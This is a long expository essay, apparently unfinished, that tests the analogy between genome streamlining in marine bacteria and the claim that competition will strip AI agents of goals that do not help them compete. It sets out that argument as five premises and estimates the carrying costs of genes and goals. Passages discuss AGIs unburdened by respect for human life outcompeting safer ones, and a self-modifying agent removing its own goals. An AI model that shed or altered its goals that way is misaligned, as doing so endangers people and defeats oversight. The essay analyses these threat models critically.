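# Where the comparison between streamlined genomes and AI goals fails

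## How microbes come to have small genomes

Genome streamlining is the evolution of small genomes by selection against unneeded DNA, which takes resources to carry and use. Microbiologists gave the idea its present form in the mid-2000s to explain why some of the most abundant bacteria in the sea have so few genes. Some people make a similar argument that if artificial intelligence (AI) agents compete with one another, they will lose any goals that do not help them compete, much as the bacteria lost genes that did not help them reproduce. This comparison relies on biology that is less settled than it looks to outsiders.

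A genome is the whole of an organism's DNA. Biologists measure its length in base pairs, the paired chemical units that spell out genes. Bacteria pack their genes tightly, with little DNA in between, so a bacterium with a shorter genome generally has fewer genes. The range is wide. Kogay, Karamycheva and colleagues (2025), in *The heterogeneous selection landscape of genome evolution in prokaryotes*, analysed genomes from about 0.11 million base pairs, in the insect symbiont *Nasuia*, to about 12 million, in the soil bacterium *Streptomyces*. (Prokaryotes are the bacteria and the archaea, the two great groups of cells without a nucleus.)

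### *Pelagibacter*

The standard example of a streamlined genome is that of *Pelagibacter ubique*, a marine bacterium in the SAR11 group. SAR11 bacteria live throughout the oceans and make up about a quarter of all microbial cells there. *Pelagibacter* was the first of them to be grown in culture. *Genome streamlining in a cosmopolitan oceanic bacterium* (Giovannoni, Tripp and colleagues, 2005) reported that its genome has 1,308,759 base pairs, the fewest then known in a free-living microorganism (one that does not depend on a host). Scientific American's *Lean Gene Machine* put the number of genes at 1,354.

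The genome has little padding. It has no pseudogenes (broken remains of former genes), no transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome) and few duplicated genes. The gaps between its genes were the shortest then known in any cell. Parasites with small genomes typically lose the ability to make their own building materials, but *Pelagibacter* has kept complete pathways for all 20 amino acids and nearly all cofactors, the helper molecules that enzymes need.

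Later work qualified that last point. In their review *Implications of streamlining theory for microbial ecology*, Giovannoni, Thrash and Temperton (2014) noted that *Pelagibacter* lacks the common genes for making the amino acid glycine, so it must get glycine, or something it can turn into glycine, from the surrounding water. It also lacks the usual pathway for using sulfate, the common form of sulfur in the sea, and it cannot make vitamin B1 without a ready-made precursor. Most bacteria switch whole sets of genes on and off as conditions change, but *Pelagibacter* has very little of the machinery for this. It kept features that suit a cell living on a thin, steady supply of small organic molecules: full respiration, a pump that draws energy from light, and many transport proteins, which accounted for 67% of the cell's protein in one study in the Sargasso Sea.

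Some of the lost genes would have let the cell respond to a wider range of conditions than it usually meets. The small genome does not make *Pelagibacter* divide quickly. It never divides more than once a day in culture, and researchers have found no correlation between genome size and generation time across bacteria. If a small genome is an advantage, it is probably because the cell needs less material and can be smaller.

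### Selection, drift and population size

Suppose a mutation deletes a gene, and cells with the deletion leave on average one part in a million more descendants per generation than cells without it. The deletion has a selection coefficient, s, of 10⁻⁶. In an infinite population, it would be certain to spread, given time. In a real population, chance also affects which cells reproduce. The resulting random change in the frequency of traits is called genetic drift, and it is stronger in smaller populations. Biologists quantify drift using the effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. Ne is often orders of magnitude smaller than the actual number of cells, because populations crash and recover, and because a few successful clones may leave most of the descendants.

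Selection can act on a cost or a benefit only when s is larger than roughly 1/Ne. Below that, drift swamps it. (Some authors put the boundary at 1/(2Ne), but the change from one regime to the other is gradual and the factor of two matters little.) The reason is visible in the formula for the probability that a new mutation spreads through the whole population, in the form that Sela, Wolf and Koonin (2018), in *Estimation of universal and taxon-specific parameters of prokaryotic genome evolution*, use:

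F(s) = s / (1 − e^(−Ne·s))

As s approaches zero, F approaches 1/Ne, the chance that a neutral mutation, one with no effect, will spread. For the deletion with s = 10⁻⁶ in a population with an Ne of 10,000, Ne·s is 0.01, and the deletion is only half a percent more likely to spread than a neutral mutation. In a population with an Ne of 100 million, Ne·s is 100, and the same deletion is a hundred times more likely to spread than a neutral one.

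### Three causes of gene loss

Streamlining theory applies this rule to the open ocean. Selection can act on very small advantages when Ne is very large, and needing less of a nutrient is an advantage when that nutrient is scarce. A cell with less DNA needs less nitrogen and phosphorus to divide. It can also be smaller, which gives it more surface for its volume and lets it take up nutrients faster. Giovannoni and colleagues review evidence for the theory. Streamlined marine bacteria tend to use DNA bases and amino acids that contain less nitrogen. Average genome size, estimated from DNA in environmental samples, was about 1.6 million base pairs in the nutrient-poor Sargasso Sea and 4.7 million in soil.

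The same review describes several difficulties for the theory. Evidence that small genomes reduce a cell's need for phosphorus is weak. Small genomes also occur among bacteria in a groundwater aquifer where nitrogen was not scarce, and many abundant bacteria, including some in the open sea, have large genomes. The review proposes that a cell's way of life sets a minimum genome size. For example, a bacterium that must find scattered patches of food and digest whatever is there needs the genes to do so. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any genome size will fit some way of life.

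A cell can also lose a vital function if its neighbours keep supplying it. The photosynthetic bacterium *Prochlorococcus*, the other famous case of a small genome in the ocean, is harmed by hydrogen peroxide but lacks a gene for breaking it down. Other microbes remove the peroxide from the water, so *Prochlorococcus* benefits without spending resources on the enzyme.

Bacteria that live inside insects reach small genomes by a different process. *Buchnera*, which lives in aphids, passes from mother to offspring in small numbers, so its effective population is far smaller than its total number of cells. *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture* cites an estimate of about 10⁶ for this effective population, at the bottom of the range for most bacteria (10⁶ to 10⁹). In outline, the host supplies a nutrient, so the bacterium no longer needs its own genes for making it. Mutations break those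 genes, and selection does not prevent this. The broken genes remain as pseudogenes until deletions remove them. In a small enough population, drift can remove useful genes too, because selection is too weak to protect them. The process leaves traces that *Pelagibacter* lacks, mainly pseudogenes. The leprosy bacterium, which lives inside human cells and probably went through something similar, has 1,116 of them, while its close relative the tuberculosis bacterium has 6.

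The third cause is deletion bias, the tendency of bacterial mutations to delete more DNA than they insert. Under this bias, a gene that selection doesn't maintain will eventually disappear, even if carrying it doesn't put the cell at a disadvantage. *Spontaneous mutations of a model heterotrophic marine bacterium* reported the bias in a member of the roseobacters, a common marine group, and concluded that it could by itself explain a sizable part of the variation in genome size among them.

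These causes can work together, as drift and deletion bias clearly do in symbionts. But streamlining has two requirements that the other causes don't: a surplus gene must reduce its carrier's fitness, and the population must be large enough for selection to act on that effect.

### A model without streamlining

Sela, Wolf and Koonin (2016), in *Theory of prokaryotic genome evolution*, set out a mathematical model in which these forces compete. It treats a genome as a number of genes that goes up or down by one at a time. Cells acquire genes, mostly from other cells, at a rate α and lose them at a rate β, and the formula for F gives the share of those changes that spread. If gaining a gene has selection coefficient s, losing one has −s. Genome size settles where gains and losses balance, that is, where α·F(s) = β·F(−s). Since F(s) divided by F(−s) comes to e^(Ne·s), the balance point is

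β/α = e^(Ne·s)

The left side is the deletion bias, defined here as the ratio of deletions to acquisitions. If deletions outnumber acquisitions, the ratio is above 1 and s has to be positive, so an extra gene is beneficial on average at the balance point. For a streamlined genome to be at balance, extra genes would have to be harmful on average, and acquisitions would have to be frequent enough to stop the genome from shrinking further.

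Because the genomes fitted the first description, *Theory of prokaryotic genome evolution* attributes genome size to a balance between deletion bias and the benefit of additional genes, rather than to streamlining. That benefit diminishes as the genome grows. This balance also explains why microbes with large genomes tend to be more abundant and under stronger selection than those with small ones.

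In the 2018 refinement, Sela and colleagues fitted the model to 707 genomes in 60 groups of close relatives and let the groups differ. They held the benefit of a gene constant, let the deletion bias rise slightly with genome size, and reached the same conclusion. They estimated the average benefit of gaining a gene at about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times the earlier estimate but still tiny. Ne·s was around 0.1, which by the equation above corresponds to about 1.1 deletions for every acquisition.

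This considerably weakens streamlining as a general explanation of why prokaryotes have compact genomes, but weakens it less as an explanation of *Pelagibacter*. The model's s is an average over genes, lineages, environments and time, so it can be positive even if particular genes lower fitness overall in a particular sea. The common trend linking genome size to Ne also explains only about 18% of the variation between groups, so other factors account for most of the differences in their genome size.

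### The dispute over marine bacteria

Streamlining theory requires ocean bacteria with small genomes to have a large Ne, and for years researchers largely assumed that they did. *Accelerated evolution associated with genome reduction in a free-living prokaryote*, for instance, inferred weak drift from the huge field populations of *Prochlorococcus*. Researchers can estimate Ne from a population's genetic diversity at sites in the genome where mutations have no effect. This diversity should equal 2·Ne·μ, where μ is the mutation rate, but μ is hard to measure in a bacterium that barely grows in the laboratory.

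Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the mutation rate of *Prochlorococcus*. They kept 150 lines going for 1,065 days, repeatedly restarting each from a single colony so that selection had almost no effect, and then sequenced the 141 lines that survived. The mutation rate was 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per site per generation. Combined with the diversity in four wild populations, this gave an average effective population size (Ne) of about 1.7 × 10⁷. Earlier researchers had estimated Ne at about 10⁹ and argued that the true value was closer to 10¹³. Most of the gap arises because the older estimate treated a whole branch of the family tree as one population, which inflates the diversity. An Ne of 1.7 × 10⁷ is lower than that of many free-living bacteria with much larger genomes, the opposite of what streamlining theory would lead one to expect.

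A second test found the same reversal. In *A neutral process of genome reduction in marine bacterioplankton*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared four roseobacter species with genomes of 2.6, 3.5, 4.4 and 4.6 million base pairs. Species with smaller genomes had a smaller Ne and a higher mutation rate, and the researchers concluded that drift was the main cause of the shrinkage. The sample is small, and they write that their finding "discounts, but is insufficient to reject" streamlining, because streamlining should work best in the poorest waters of the open ocean, and roseobacters are most common near coasts.

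Present-day populations may be the wrong ones to measure, because *Prochlorococcus* went through its main loss of genes long ago. *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus* (Zhang, Hellweger and Luo, 2024) dates that loss to the Snowball Earth glaciations. The study looked at mutations that replace one amino acid with a chemically very different one, which do more harm than mild replacements, and found an excess of them dating from the time of the gene loss. In computer simulations, such an excess appeared only when Ne fell to about 10⁴ to 10⁵ or lower, as in insect symbionts. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* had instead attributed the loss to selection removing many genes of small effect. The simulations favour drift, though their threshold depends on how harmful the model makes each kind of mutation. Haiwei Luo of the Chinese University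 of Hong Kong is an author of all three of the recent papers that favour drift, so the case for drift rests heavily on one research group.

Filatov and Kirkpatrick (2024) challenge the low figures most directly in *How does evolution work in superabundant microbes?*. Half a litre of seawater, they note, can hold as many cells as the estimated Ne of an entire ocean-wide species. They propose that the estimation method fails in such populations because it assumes that some mutations are neutral. If the true Ne is enormous, even minute effects exceed 1/Ne, so hardly any mutation is neutral. Selection then removes most new variants and keeps diversity low, and a formula that infers Ne from diversity gives far too small an estimate. The proposal is coherent, though not yet confirmed by measurement, and it would restore the conditions that streamlining needs.

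Even if an Ne of 1.7 × 10⁷ is taken at face value, selection can still act against anything that reduces fitness by more than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per generation. Whether a surplus gene reduces fitness that much is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues also allow that selection may now be keeping the *Prochlorococcus* genome small, whatever first made it small.

*Pelagibacter*, the best-known example of streamlining, is still a plausible one, but it hasn't been tested by measuring Ne. As of early 2024, nobody had used Chen and colleagues' method to measure the Ne of SAR11, the group *Pelagibacter* belongs to. *Pelagibacter* cells exchange DNA far more than those of *Prochlorococcus*, which makes selection more effective, and Zhang and colleagues accept that selection may have mattered more in *Pelagibacter*.

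Koonin, who helped develop the 2016 model, has since moved towards a mixed view. Kogay and colleagues, including Koonin, used a much larger collection of 791 groups of related genomes to examine where smaller genomes are under stronger selection, as streamlining implies. Archaea showed this pattern, with a strong correlation of −0.82 between genome size and strength of selection. In bacteria the relationship was mostly the reverse, though weak (0.28), and only one order clearly showed the streamlining pattern. Only 19 of the groups were archaea, but random samples of 19 bacterial groups never produced a similar correlation. Both this study and the 2016 model infer the strength of selection from the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations. Chen and colleagues regard that ratio as unreliable because it mixes effective population size (Ne) with the selection coefficient (s), and either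 can vary between lineages. Kogay and colleagues still name SAR11 as a case of streamlining, based on earlier studies. On present evidence, streamlining probably explains some small genomes, but it is not the usual reason bacteria lose genes.

### Four terms from AI

Current AI models are neural networks. A network's **weights** are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to its input. **Fine-tuning** is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. An **instance** is one running copy of a model, and many instances can run at once from the same weights. A **final goal** is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If an agent earns money only to pay for medical research, the money is not a final goal.

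## The argument from lean microbes to lean AI goals

The worry that competition might strip agents of what they value is older than today's AI systems and did not originate in the study of bacteria. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argued against assuming that evolution will keep producing good outcomes. People enjoy humour, love, play and conversation for their own sake. The dispositions behind these pleasures helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to help.

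Most of the paper concerns uploads, human minds scanned from brains and run on computers. In one scenario, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually even to make decisions about their own lives. An upload that insists on doing its own thinking may enjoy it as a hobby, like growing vegetables, but more efficient competitors gradually displace it. The result could be a rich society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep both consciousness and their old interests. They might run out of resources and die out, or survive with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom considers either outcome a disaster.

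Bostrom presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and considers several reasons it might not happen. Apparently useless behaviour can survive because it signals quality, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much of it, since uploads need not attract mates and could have an auditor verify their qualities more efficiently. Agents can also form alliances, which plants and most animals cannot, so the less efficient kind could survive even in an open conflict.

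Bostrom also considers what could stop the process. Error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, but new kinds of agent could still arise through learning, enhancement or new combinations of modules, and some members of the original population might already care about little except multiplying. The alternative is to change which agents selection favours, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic agents. A single country that did this would fall behind rivals that did not, and selection would then act between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process.

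### Sotala's comparison

Bostrom was mainly concerned with human traits. In 2012, Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* extended the worry to AI goals and added a biological comparison. The essay opens with an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman in which a virus's genetic material shrank drastically once it only had to be copied. Sotala argues that an environment constrains which organisms can live in it, and that when a constraint disappears, the traits organisms needed to cope with it become a burden, which is why fish in dark caves lose their sight.

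The essay then lists six constraints that technology may loosen. Two come from Bostrom's scenarios, and another is our present inability to build superintelligent artificial general intelligences (AGIs). Sotala suggests that once people can build them, AGIs "not burdened with the constraints of respecting human life and property" may outcompete those that want to protect humanity, as the shrunken RNA outcompeted the original. Sotala, who is more pessimistic than Bostrom, thinks the eventual dominance of minds very unlike ours seems inevitable and expects attempts to build a singleton to fail.

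### What happened in the test tube

Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois worked with Qβ, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation* gives its length as 4,217 nucleotides. Its genes encode proteins for entering and bursting the host cell, a protein coat, and part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the viral RNA. The laboratory had learned to purify this enzyme. In a tube that already contains it, the RNA needs only the parts of its sequence that let the enzyme recognise it, and none of its genes, to be copied.

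In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to RNA molecules if the only demand on them were to multiply as fast as possible. They put 0.2 micrograms of viral RNA into 0.25 millilitres of solution with replicase and the building blocks of RNA, and kept it at 35°C for 20 minutes. Then they moved 0.02 millilitres into a fresh tube, and repeated the process for a total of 74 transfers. Replicase finishes copying short molecules sooner than long ones, so stopping the reaction early favours short molecules. To exploit this, the researchers cut the time per tube in stages from 20 minutes to 5.

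After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the ninth, the full-length viral RNA had disappeared. By the end, the molecule had lost 83% of its length and produced new copies 15 times as fast. Shortness explains only part of that gain. A molecule 17% as long should take about a sixth of the time to copy. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster synthesis, which Mills and colleagues attributed to the molecule working better with the enzyme. A short piece could not succeed on length alone, because the enzyme does not copy random fragments of the viral RNA. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three original genes but kept the recognition sequence.

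This is much clearer evidence that selection can shrink a genome than anything from the ocean. The first tube held something like 10¹¹ RNA molecules, and the short ones had an enormous advantage, so drift is not a serious alternative explanation. But the short molecules spread because they were quicker to copy, whereas streamlining theory proposes that a small genome benefits *Pelagibacter* by saving material.

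### The wrong monster

Sotala reports that 4,500 bases shrank to 220 in 74 generations. The starting length is about right, but the final length is wrong, and 74 is the number of transfers, not generations. Each transfer diluted the RNA about twelvefold, so the molecules had to double three to four times per tube, or roughly 270 times over the whole experiment, to maintain their numbers.

The 1967 paper gives the final product's weight and the percentage lost. *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) gives the product's length as 550 bases, down from 3,600. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* gives 470, down from 3,300. These estimates date from before anyone had sequenced the whole genome, but both are around 500 bases, more than twice Sotala's figure.

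The smaller number seems to come from other work. In *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures*, Sumper and Luce (1975) mention an RNA of 218 nucleotides as an example of what appears when the replicase runs with no added viral RNA, and they argued that the enzyme assembles such molecules from scratch. An RNA of that origin can't be the end point of the 74 transfers. In an interview with Web of Stories, the chemist Manfred Eigen also described the shrinking viral RNA and a short "midi variant" of about this length as coming from separate experiments.

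Popular accounts have conflated them. Hutton (2012) reposted a passage from Paul Davies's book *The Fifth Miracle* (1999) that has Sotala's figures and nearly Sotala's wording, including the description of RNA that no longer has to work for a living, so Davies is probably Sotala's source, directly or indirectly. The scholarly article *Viruses and Evolution* makes the same mistake, giving 218 nucleotides after 74 generations.

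The corrected numbers only slightly weaken Sotala's use of the experiment, because the RNA still lost most of its sequence. A follow-up experiment matters more. In it, Levisohn and Spiegelman selected for other abilities, such as copying well when one of the four building blocks was scarce or when a chemical that inhibits copying was present. With the dispensable sequence already gone, the RNA improved at these tasks, in one case doubling in 1.16 minutes where an earlier variant took 1.81, but its length hardly changed.

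### The argument in five premises

Neither Bostrom nor Sotala sets the argument out in steps. Set out that way, it needs five premises. Below, "goal content" means whatever in an AI system specifies its final goals, wherever the system stores it.

1. Goal content that does not help an agent compete is costly to carry.
2. Variants without that goal content keep arising.
3. A variant can lose the goal content while its capabilities stay intact, and its copies inherit the loss.
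4. Leaner variants leave more copies because they are leaner.
5. This continues for enough generations.

The conclusion is that goals which do not help agents compete disappear from the population.

The word "because" in premise 4 excludes cases where a goal disappears for some reason other than the burden of having it. For example, a model without the goal might spread because it happens to be better at writing software.

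The number of generations premise 5 requires depends on the size of the advantage. In a large population, the ratio of a variant with selection coefficient s to its rivals grows by a factor of about e^s per generation. To go from one in a million to half the population, that ratio has to grow about a million-fold, which takes about 14/s generations because the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. An advantage of 1% needs about 1,400 generations, and an advantage of one in a million needs about 14 million. The advantage also has to be large enough that drift doesn't swamp it.

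If all five premises are true of AI agents, the conclusion follows from the ordinary theory of selection, and the argument doesn't need bacteria and viruses. Bostrom argues in roughly this way. The biology is meant to make the premises believable by showing a case in which they were all true and had the predicted result. If a premise is false, this argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Insect symbionts lose genes through drift and deletion bias without streamlining, and AI agents might likewise lose goals by some other route.

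### Which differences matter

A list of the many differences between AI models and microbes would not by itself weaken the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why, using the work of the philosopher Mary Hesse. An analogy can be pictured as a table with one column for the familiar case and one for the disputed case. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between items in the two columns. Vertical relations, typically causal, connect the items within a column. An argument by analogy takes a vertical relation from the familiar column and proposes that it also holds in the other.

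Resemblances alone can therefore be worthless. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" has among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent lines do. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also required that the other case not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the familiar one. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. The analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

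However, which features are essential depends on the inference. A box differs from a rectangle in having a third dimension, which matters for some conclusions and not for others. Paul Bartha's more recent account reflects this by requiring someone who argues by analogy to first state how the known features produce the result in the familiar case. The features used in that explanation are critical, and the argument fails if any of them is known to have no counterpart in the new case. Bartha calls such a gap a critical disanalogy.

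RNA molecules became shorter in Spiegelman's test-tube experiment because extra sequence slowed copying, shorter molecules appeared, and these were copied faster over many rounds. This explanation doesn't depend on RNA being a chemical or having four kinds of base, so it doesn't matter here that AI models consist of numbers on computer chips. The table lists the differences that do affect whether the explanation applies to AI goals.

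| Premise | What made it true of the RNA | Difference in AI that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost | A longer molecule took longer to copy | Storing a goal may cost almost nothing, though acting on it may cost a lot |
| 2. Variation | The copying process kept producing shortened molecules | Computers can copy weights exactly, and developers make many changes on purpose |
| 3. Separate loss, inherited | The experimenters supplied the enzyme, so the RNA could lose its genes and still get copied | A network may not store goals apart from capabilities, and some goal content may lie outside the weights |
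| 4. Success through leanness | Molecules that finished sooner took a larger share of the next tube | People decide which models to copy, and may not care how lean they are |
| 5. Enough generations | The process ran for 74 transfers under steady pressure for speed | AI lineages may be short, and what counts as success may change from one model to the next |

Sotala's own example contains the difference listed under premise 1. Surplus RNA was a handicap because the enzyme had to copy it, whereas respect for human life would handicap an AGI because of the things it would refuse to do. Carl Shulman's reply to worries of this kind and Joe Carlsmith's later version of the argument both depend on how large that handicap would be. Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI agents would form a population on which natural selection acts, which premises 2 to 5 assume.

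How much a difference weakens the analogy also depends on how strong a conclusion the analogy is meant to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that show an idea is worth investigating from analogies that make it probable to some degree. Bostrom needs only the weaker kind of support, because his paper aims to reduce confidence that evolution will turn out well. Sotala's claim of near-inevitability requires all five premises to hold firmly and for a long time.

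A difference between the two cases can also help the argument. Shortened RNA arose through copying errors, but a developer can try to remove a goal directly, and an agent able to modify itself could try too. Human control could therefore supply the variants that premise 2 requires, even though it might also undermine premise 4.

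## What it costs to carry a gene and to carry a goal

Premise 1 is that goal content that does not help an agent compete is a burden to carry. The matching claim about genes is well supported. A cell has to build every stretch of DNA it keeps, and biochemists know enough about the resources this takes to estimate how much one surplus gene slows a cell down. A similar estimate is possible for a goal in a neural network, but it is much rougher.

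The **carrying cost** of a gene or a goal consists of the resources needed to store and copy it, whether or not it affects behaviour. The **acting cost** of a goal is what an agent loses in competition by behaving as the goal requires. If a company aims to protect rivers, keeping a paragraph about rivers in its handbook is a carrying cost, while turning down a cheap supplier that pollutes is an acting cost.

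### The price of a gene

Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, measured the energy requirements of genes in ATP, the molecule that cells break down to power most of their chemistry. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a book chapter that draws heavily on their work, reports that building a bacterium of one cubic micrometre, about the size of *E. coli*, takes about 30 billion ATP molecules. This total includes the ATP the cell could have made by burning its raw materials instead of building with them.

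A cell uses about 100 ATP to copy each base pair of its DNA, because it must make two new nucleotides at about 50 ATP each. A gene of 1,000 base pairs therefore takes about 100,000 ATP each time the cell copies its genome, even if the cell never uses the gene. If the cell does use it, it copies the gene into RNA, usually a handful of molecules at a time. These break down quickly and need replacing, so the RNA takes a few times as much ATP as the DNA. Making protein from the RNA takes by far the most. An average *E. coli* gene accounts for about 2,250 protein molecules per cell, each about 300 amino acids long, at roughly 40 ATP per amino acid. That comes to 27 million ATP, about 270 times as much as the DNA.

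To turn a cost into a selection coefficient, let c be the gene's cost and C the cell's whole budget. A cell with the gene needs more energy before it can divide, so its division time T grows by the fraction c/C. A population that doubles every T grows at the rate ln(2)/T. Over one generation, then, cells with the gene fall behind by about

s ≈ ln(2) × c/C ≈ 0.69 × c/C

For almost all *E. coli* genes, the total cost gives an s between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. Researchers have found fitness losses of this size when they added gene copies to microbes or made cells use a gene more heavily.

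Most of the resources a gene uses go into making its protein, so a mutation that switches off a useless gene saves most of them while leaving the DNA in place. Bacteria still make a lot of protein they do not currently need. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* examined most of the proteins in *E. coli* growing on glucose. Genes with no detectable benefit under those conditions accounted for 31% of protein production, or about 22% after a correction for genes that can substitute for each other. Many of these genes probably help under other conditions, which would explain why selection has not removed them.

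### A surplus gene in the ocean

Take a genome of 1.3 million base pairs, like that of *Pelagibacter*, and suppose that DNA uses 2% of the cell's budget. The 2% is only illustrative, though at 100 ATP per base pair it would be about right for a cell of a quarter of a cubic micrometre. A useless gene of 1,000 base pairs makes up 1/1,300 of the genome, so it uses about 0.000015 of the budget. That figure will do as a rough value of s. (The factor of 0.69 lowers it to about 0.00001, which changes nothing below.)

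If Ne is 100 million, selection can act on fitness differences above about 0.00000001, and the gene's selective disadvantage is over a thousand times that. If Ne is 10,000, the threshold is 0.0001, and drift outweighs the disadvantage. Even at Chen and colleagues' low estimate of Ne for *Prochlorococcus*, a silent gene of this length would be disadvantageous enough for selection to remove it. By the 14/s rule, cells without the gene need about a million generations to go from one in a million to half the population, which would take at least 2,500 years at *Pelagibacter*'s slow rate of division.

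Energy may not be the main burden of carrying extra DNA. Streamlining theory stresses scarce nutrients, though the evidence for phosphorus used to be weak. In *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size*, Caceres, Krasovec and colleagues (2026) counted the phosphorus and nitrogen atoms in phytoplankton's extra DNA and compared them with the smallest amount of each nutrient a cell can live on. Each base pair contains two atoms of phosphorus. In species with a nucleus and cells of up to 100 cubic micrometres, surplus DNA took up about ten times as large a share of the cell's phosphorus needs as of its energy needs, and about five times as large a share of its nitrogen needs. In *Prochlorococcus* short of phosphorus, a single surplus base pair would be enough of a burden for selection to act on.

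Caceres and colleagues also checked these calculations against DNA from the sea. Among tiny green algae, insertions of ten or more base pairs were rarer within populations from phosphate-poor water than within those from phosphate-rich water, as the model predicts. The model also predicts more long deletions in phosphate-poor water, but the researchers did not find this. Their explanation is that a long deletion in such a compact genome usually damages something the cell needs.

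### Room in a network

Surplus sequence made Spiegelman's RNA longer, but an extra goal doesn't add weights to a network, because developers fix the number of weights before training. The model's file stays the same size and takes no longer to copy, and the network does the same arithmetic for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes.

A goal can use up capacity, the amount of information a model's weights can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information and no pattern that a model could learn in place of the string itself. The researchers measured how much a model had memorised by calculating how many fewer bits they would need to write down the strings with its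 help. This amount rose as they added more strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Suppose the description of a goal takes 200 kilobytes, roughly 30,000 words of English. That is 1.6 million bits, which would fill about 440,000 weights at 3.6 bits per weight. In a model with a trillion weights, that is a fraction of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, or less than one part in two million.

The largest network in these capacity experiments had 20 million weights, so applying the result to a trillion weights is a long extrapolation. Other methods give somewhat lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per weight, and *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 0.7 bits for networks whose weights are compressed to 4 bits each. At 0.7 bits, the description would need 2.3 million weights, still only about two millionths of a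 trillion-weight network.

Carrying a goal puts a model at some disadvantage, because networks have little room to spare. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, so any capacity a goal occupies is unavailable for something else. If losing a share of capacity reduced a model's success in competition by the same share, s would be 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. That is about 25 times smaller than for the bacterial gene, and by the 14/s rule a variant without the goal would need about 32 million generations to spread. The true value for a mere description is probably even lower, since a slightly larger model is usually only very slightly better.

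A model can store a description of a goal without having the goal. For example, a model that can recite a monastic rule from memory doesn't necessarily try to follow it. To pursue a goal, a model has to work out which actions would serve it and use the result in choosing what to do. This could take far more room than storing the text, or it could take less, because a model that understands people already represents injury, consent and most of the other things that a goal about people refers to. Such a model may need little more than a link from those concepts to its choices.

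Nobody seems to have measured how many more weights a model needs to pursue a goal than to describe it. If pursuing the goal took a thousand times as many, it would take 440 million weights, and on the same assumption s would be about 40 times larger than for the bacterial gene. So the claim that a goal is almost no burden to carry depends on the model already having most of what the goal needs. That seems likely for goals about ordinary human concerns, and less likely for a goal unrelated to anything else the model does.

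Developers care about the size of the whole network, since small models are cheaper to run, but running costs don't have to rise in proportion to size. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a common design, the mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. According to *Saying, Not Knowing*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a network with 32 blocks could store nearly as much as an ordinary one of the same total size while using only 8.8% of its weights at a time. A developer could thus add capacity without a matching rise in computation, though the extra weights would still take up memory.

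Compressing a finished model is the closest thing in AI to shortening a genome, and it might well damage some of the model's goals. But a compressed model with a given goal is the same size as an equally compressed model without it, so losing that particular goal doesn't give the developer a smaller model.

### Goals in prompts

A developer can also put a goal in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it starts work. Length does matter here, because the model has to process every token. A longer description therefore takes more computation, much as a longer RNA took the replicase more time to copy.

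A 200-kilobyte description is about 50,000 tokens. For an instance that handles a million tokens during a task, that adds roughly 5% more to process. Developers can avoid part of this extra processing by reusing the processed prompt across tasks, but the model still has to attend to it while working. If agents competed on price alone, and 5% more processing meant a 5% disadvantage, agents without the prompt would spread in only about 280 generations.

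Premise 1 is therefore true of long prompts, and the burden can be much larger than that of a bacterial gene. But this pressure acts on the text. A developer could remove nearly all of the burden and keep the goal by cutting the description to a few hundred words, or by fine-tuning the model to behave the same way without the prompt.

### Goals that can wait

In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that carrying a goal other than expansion would be a negligible burden even in a race to colonise space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that send out self-replicating probes. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other, which he called the Locusts, wants only to expand as fast as possible.

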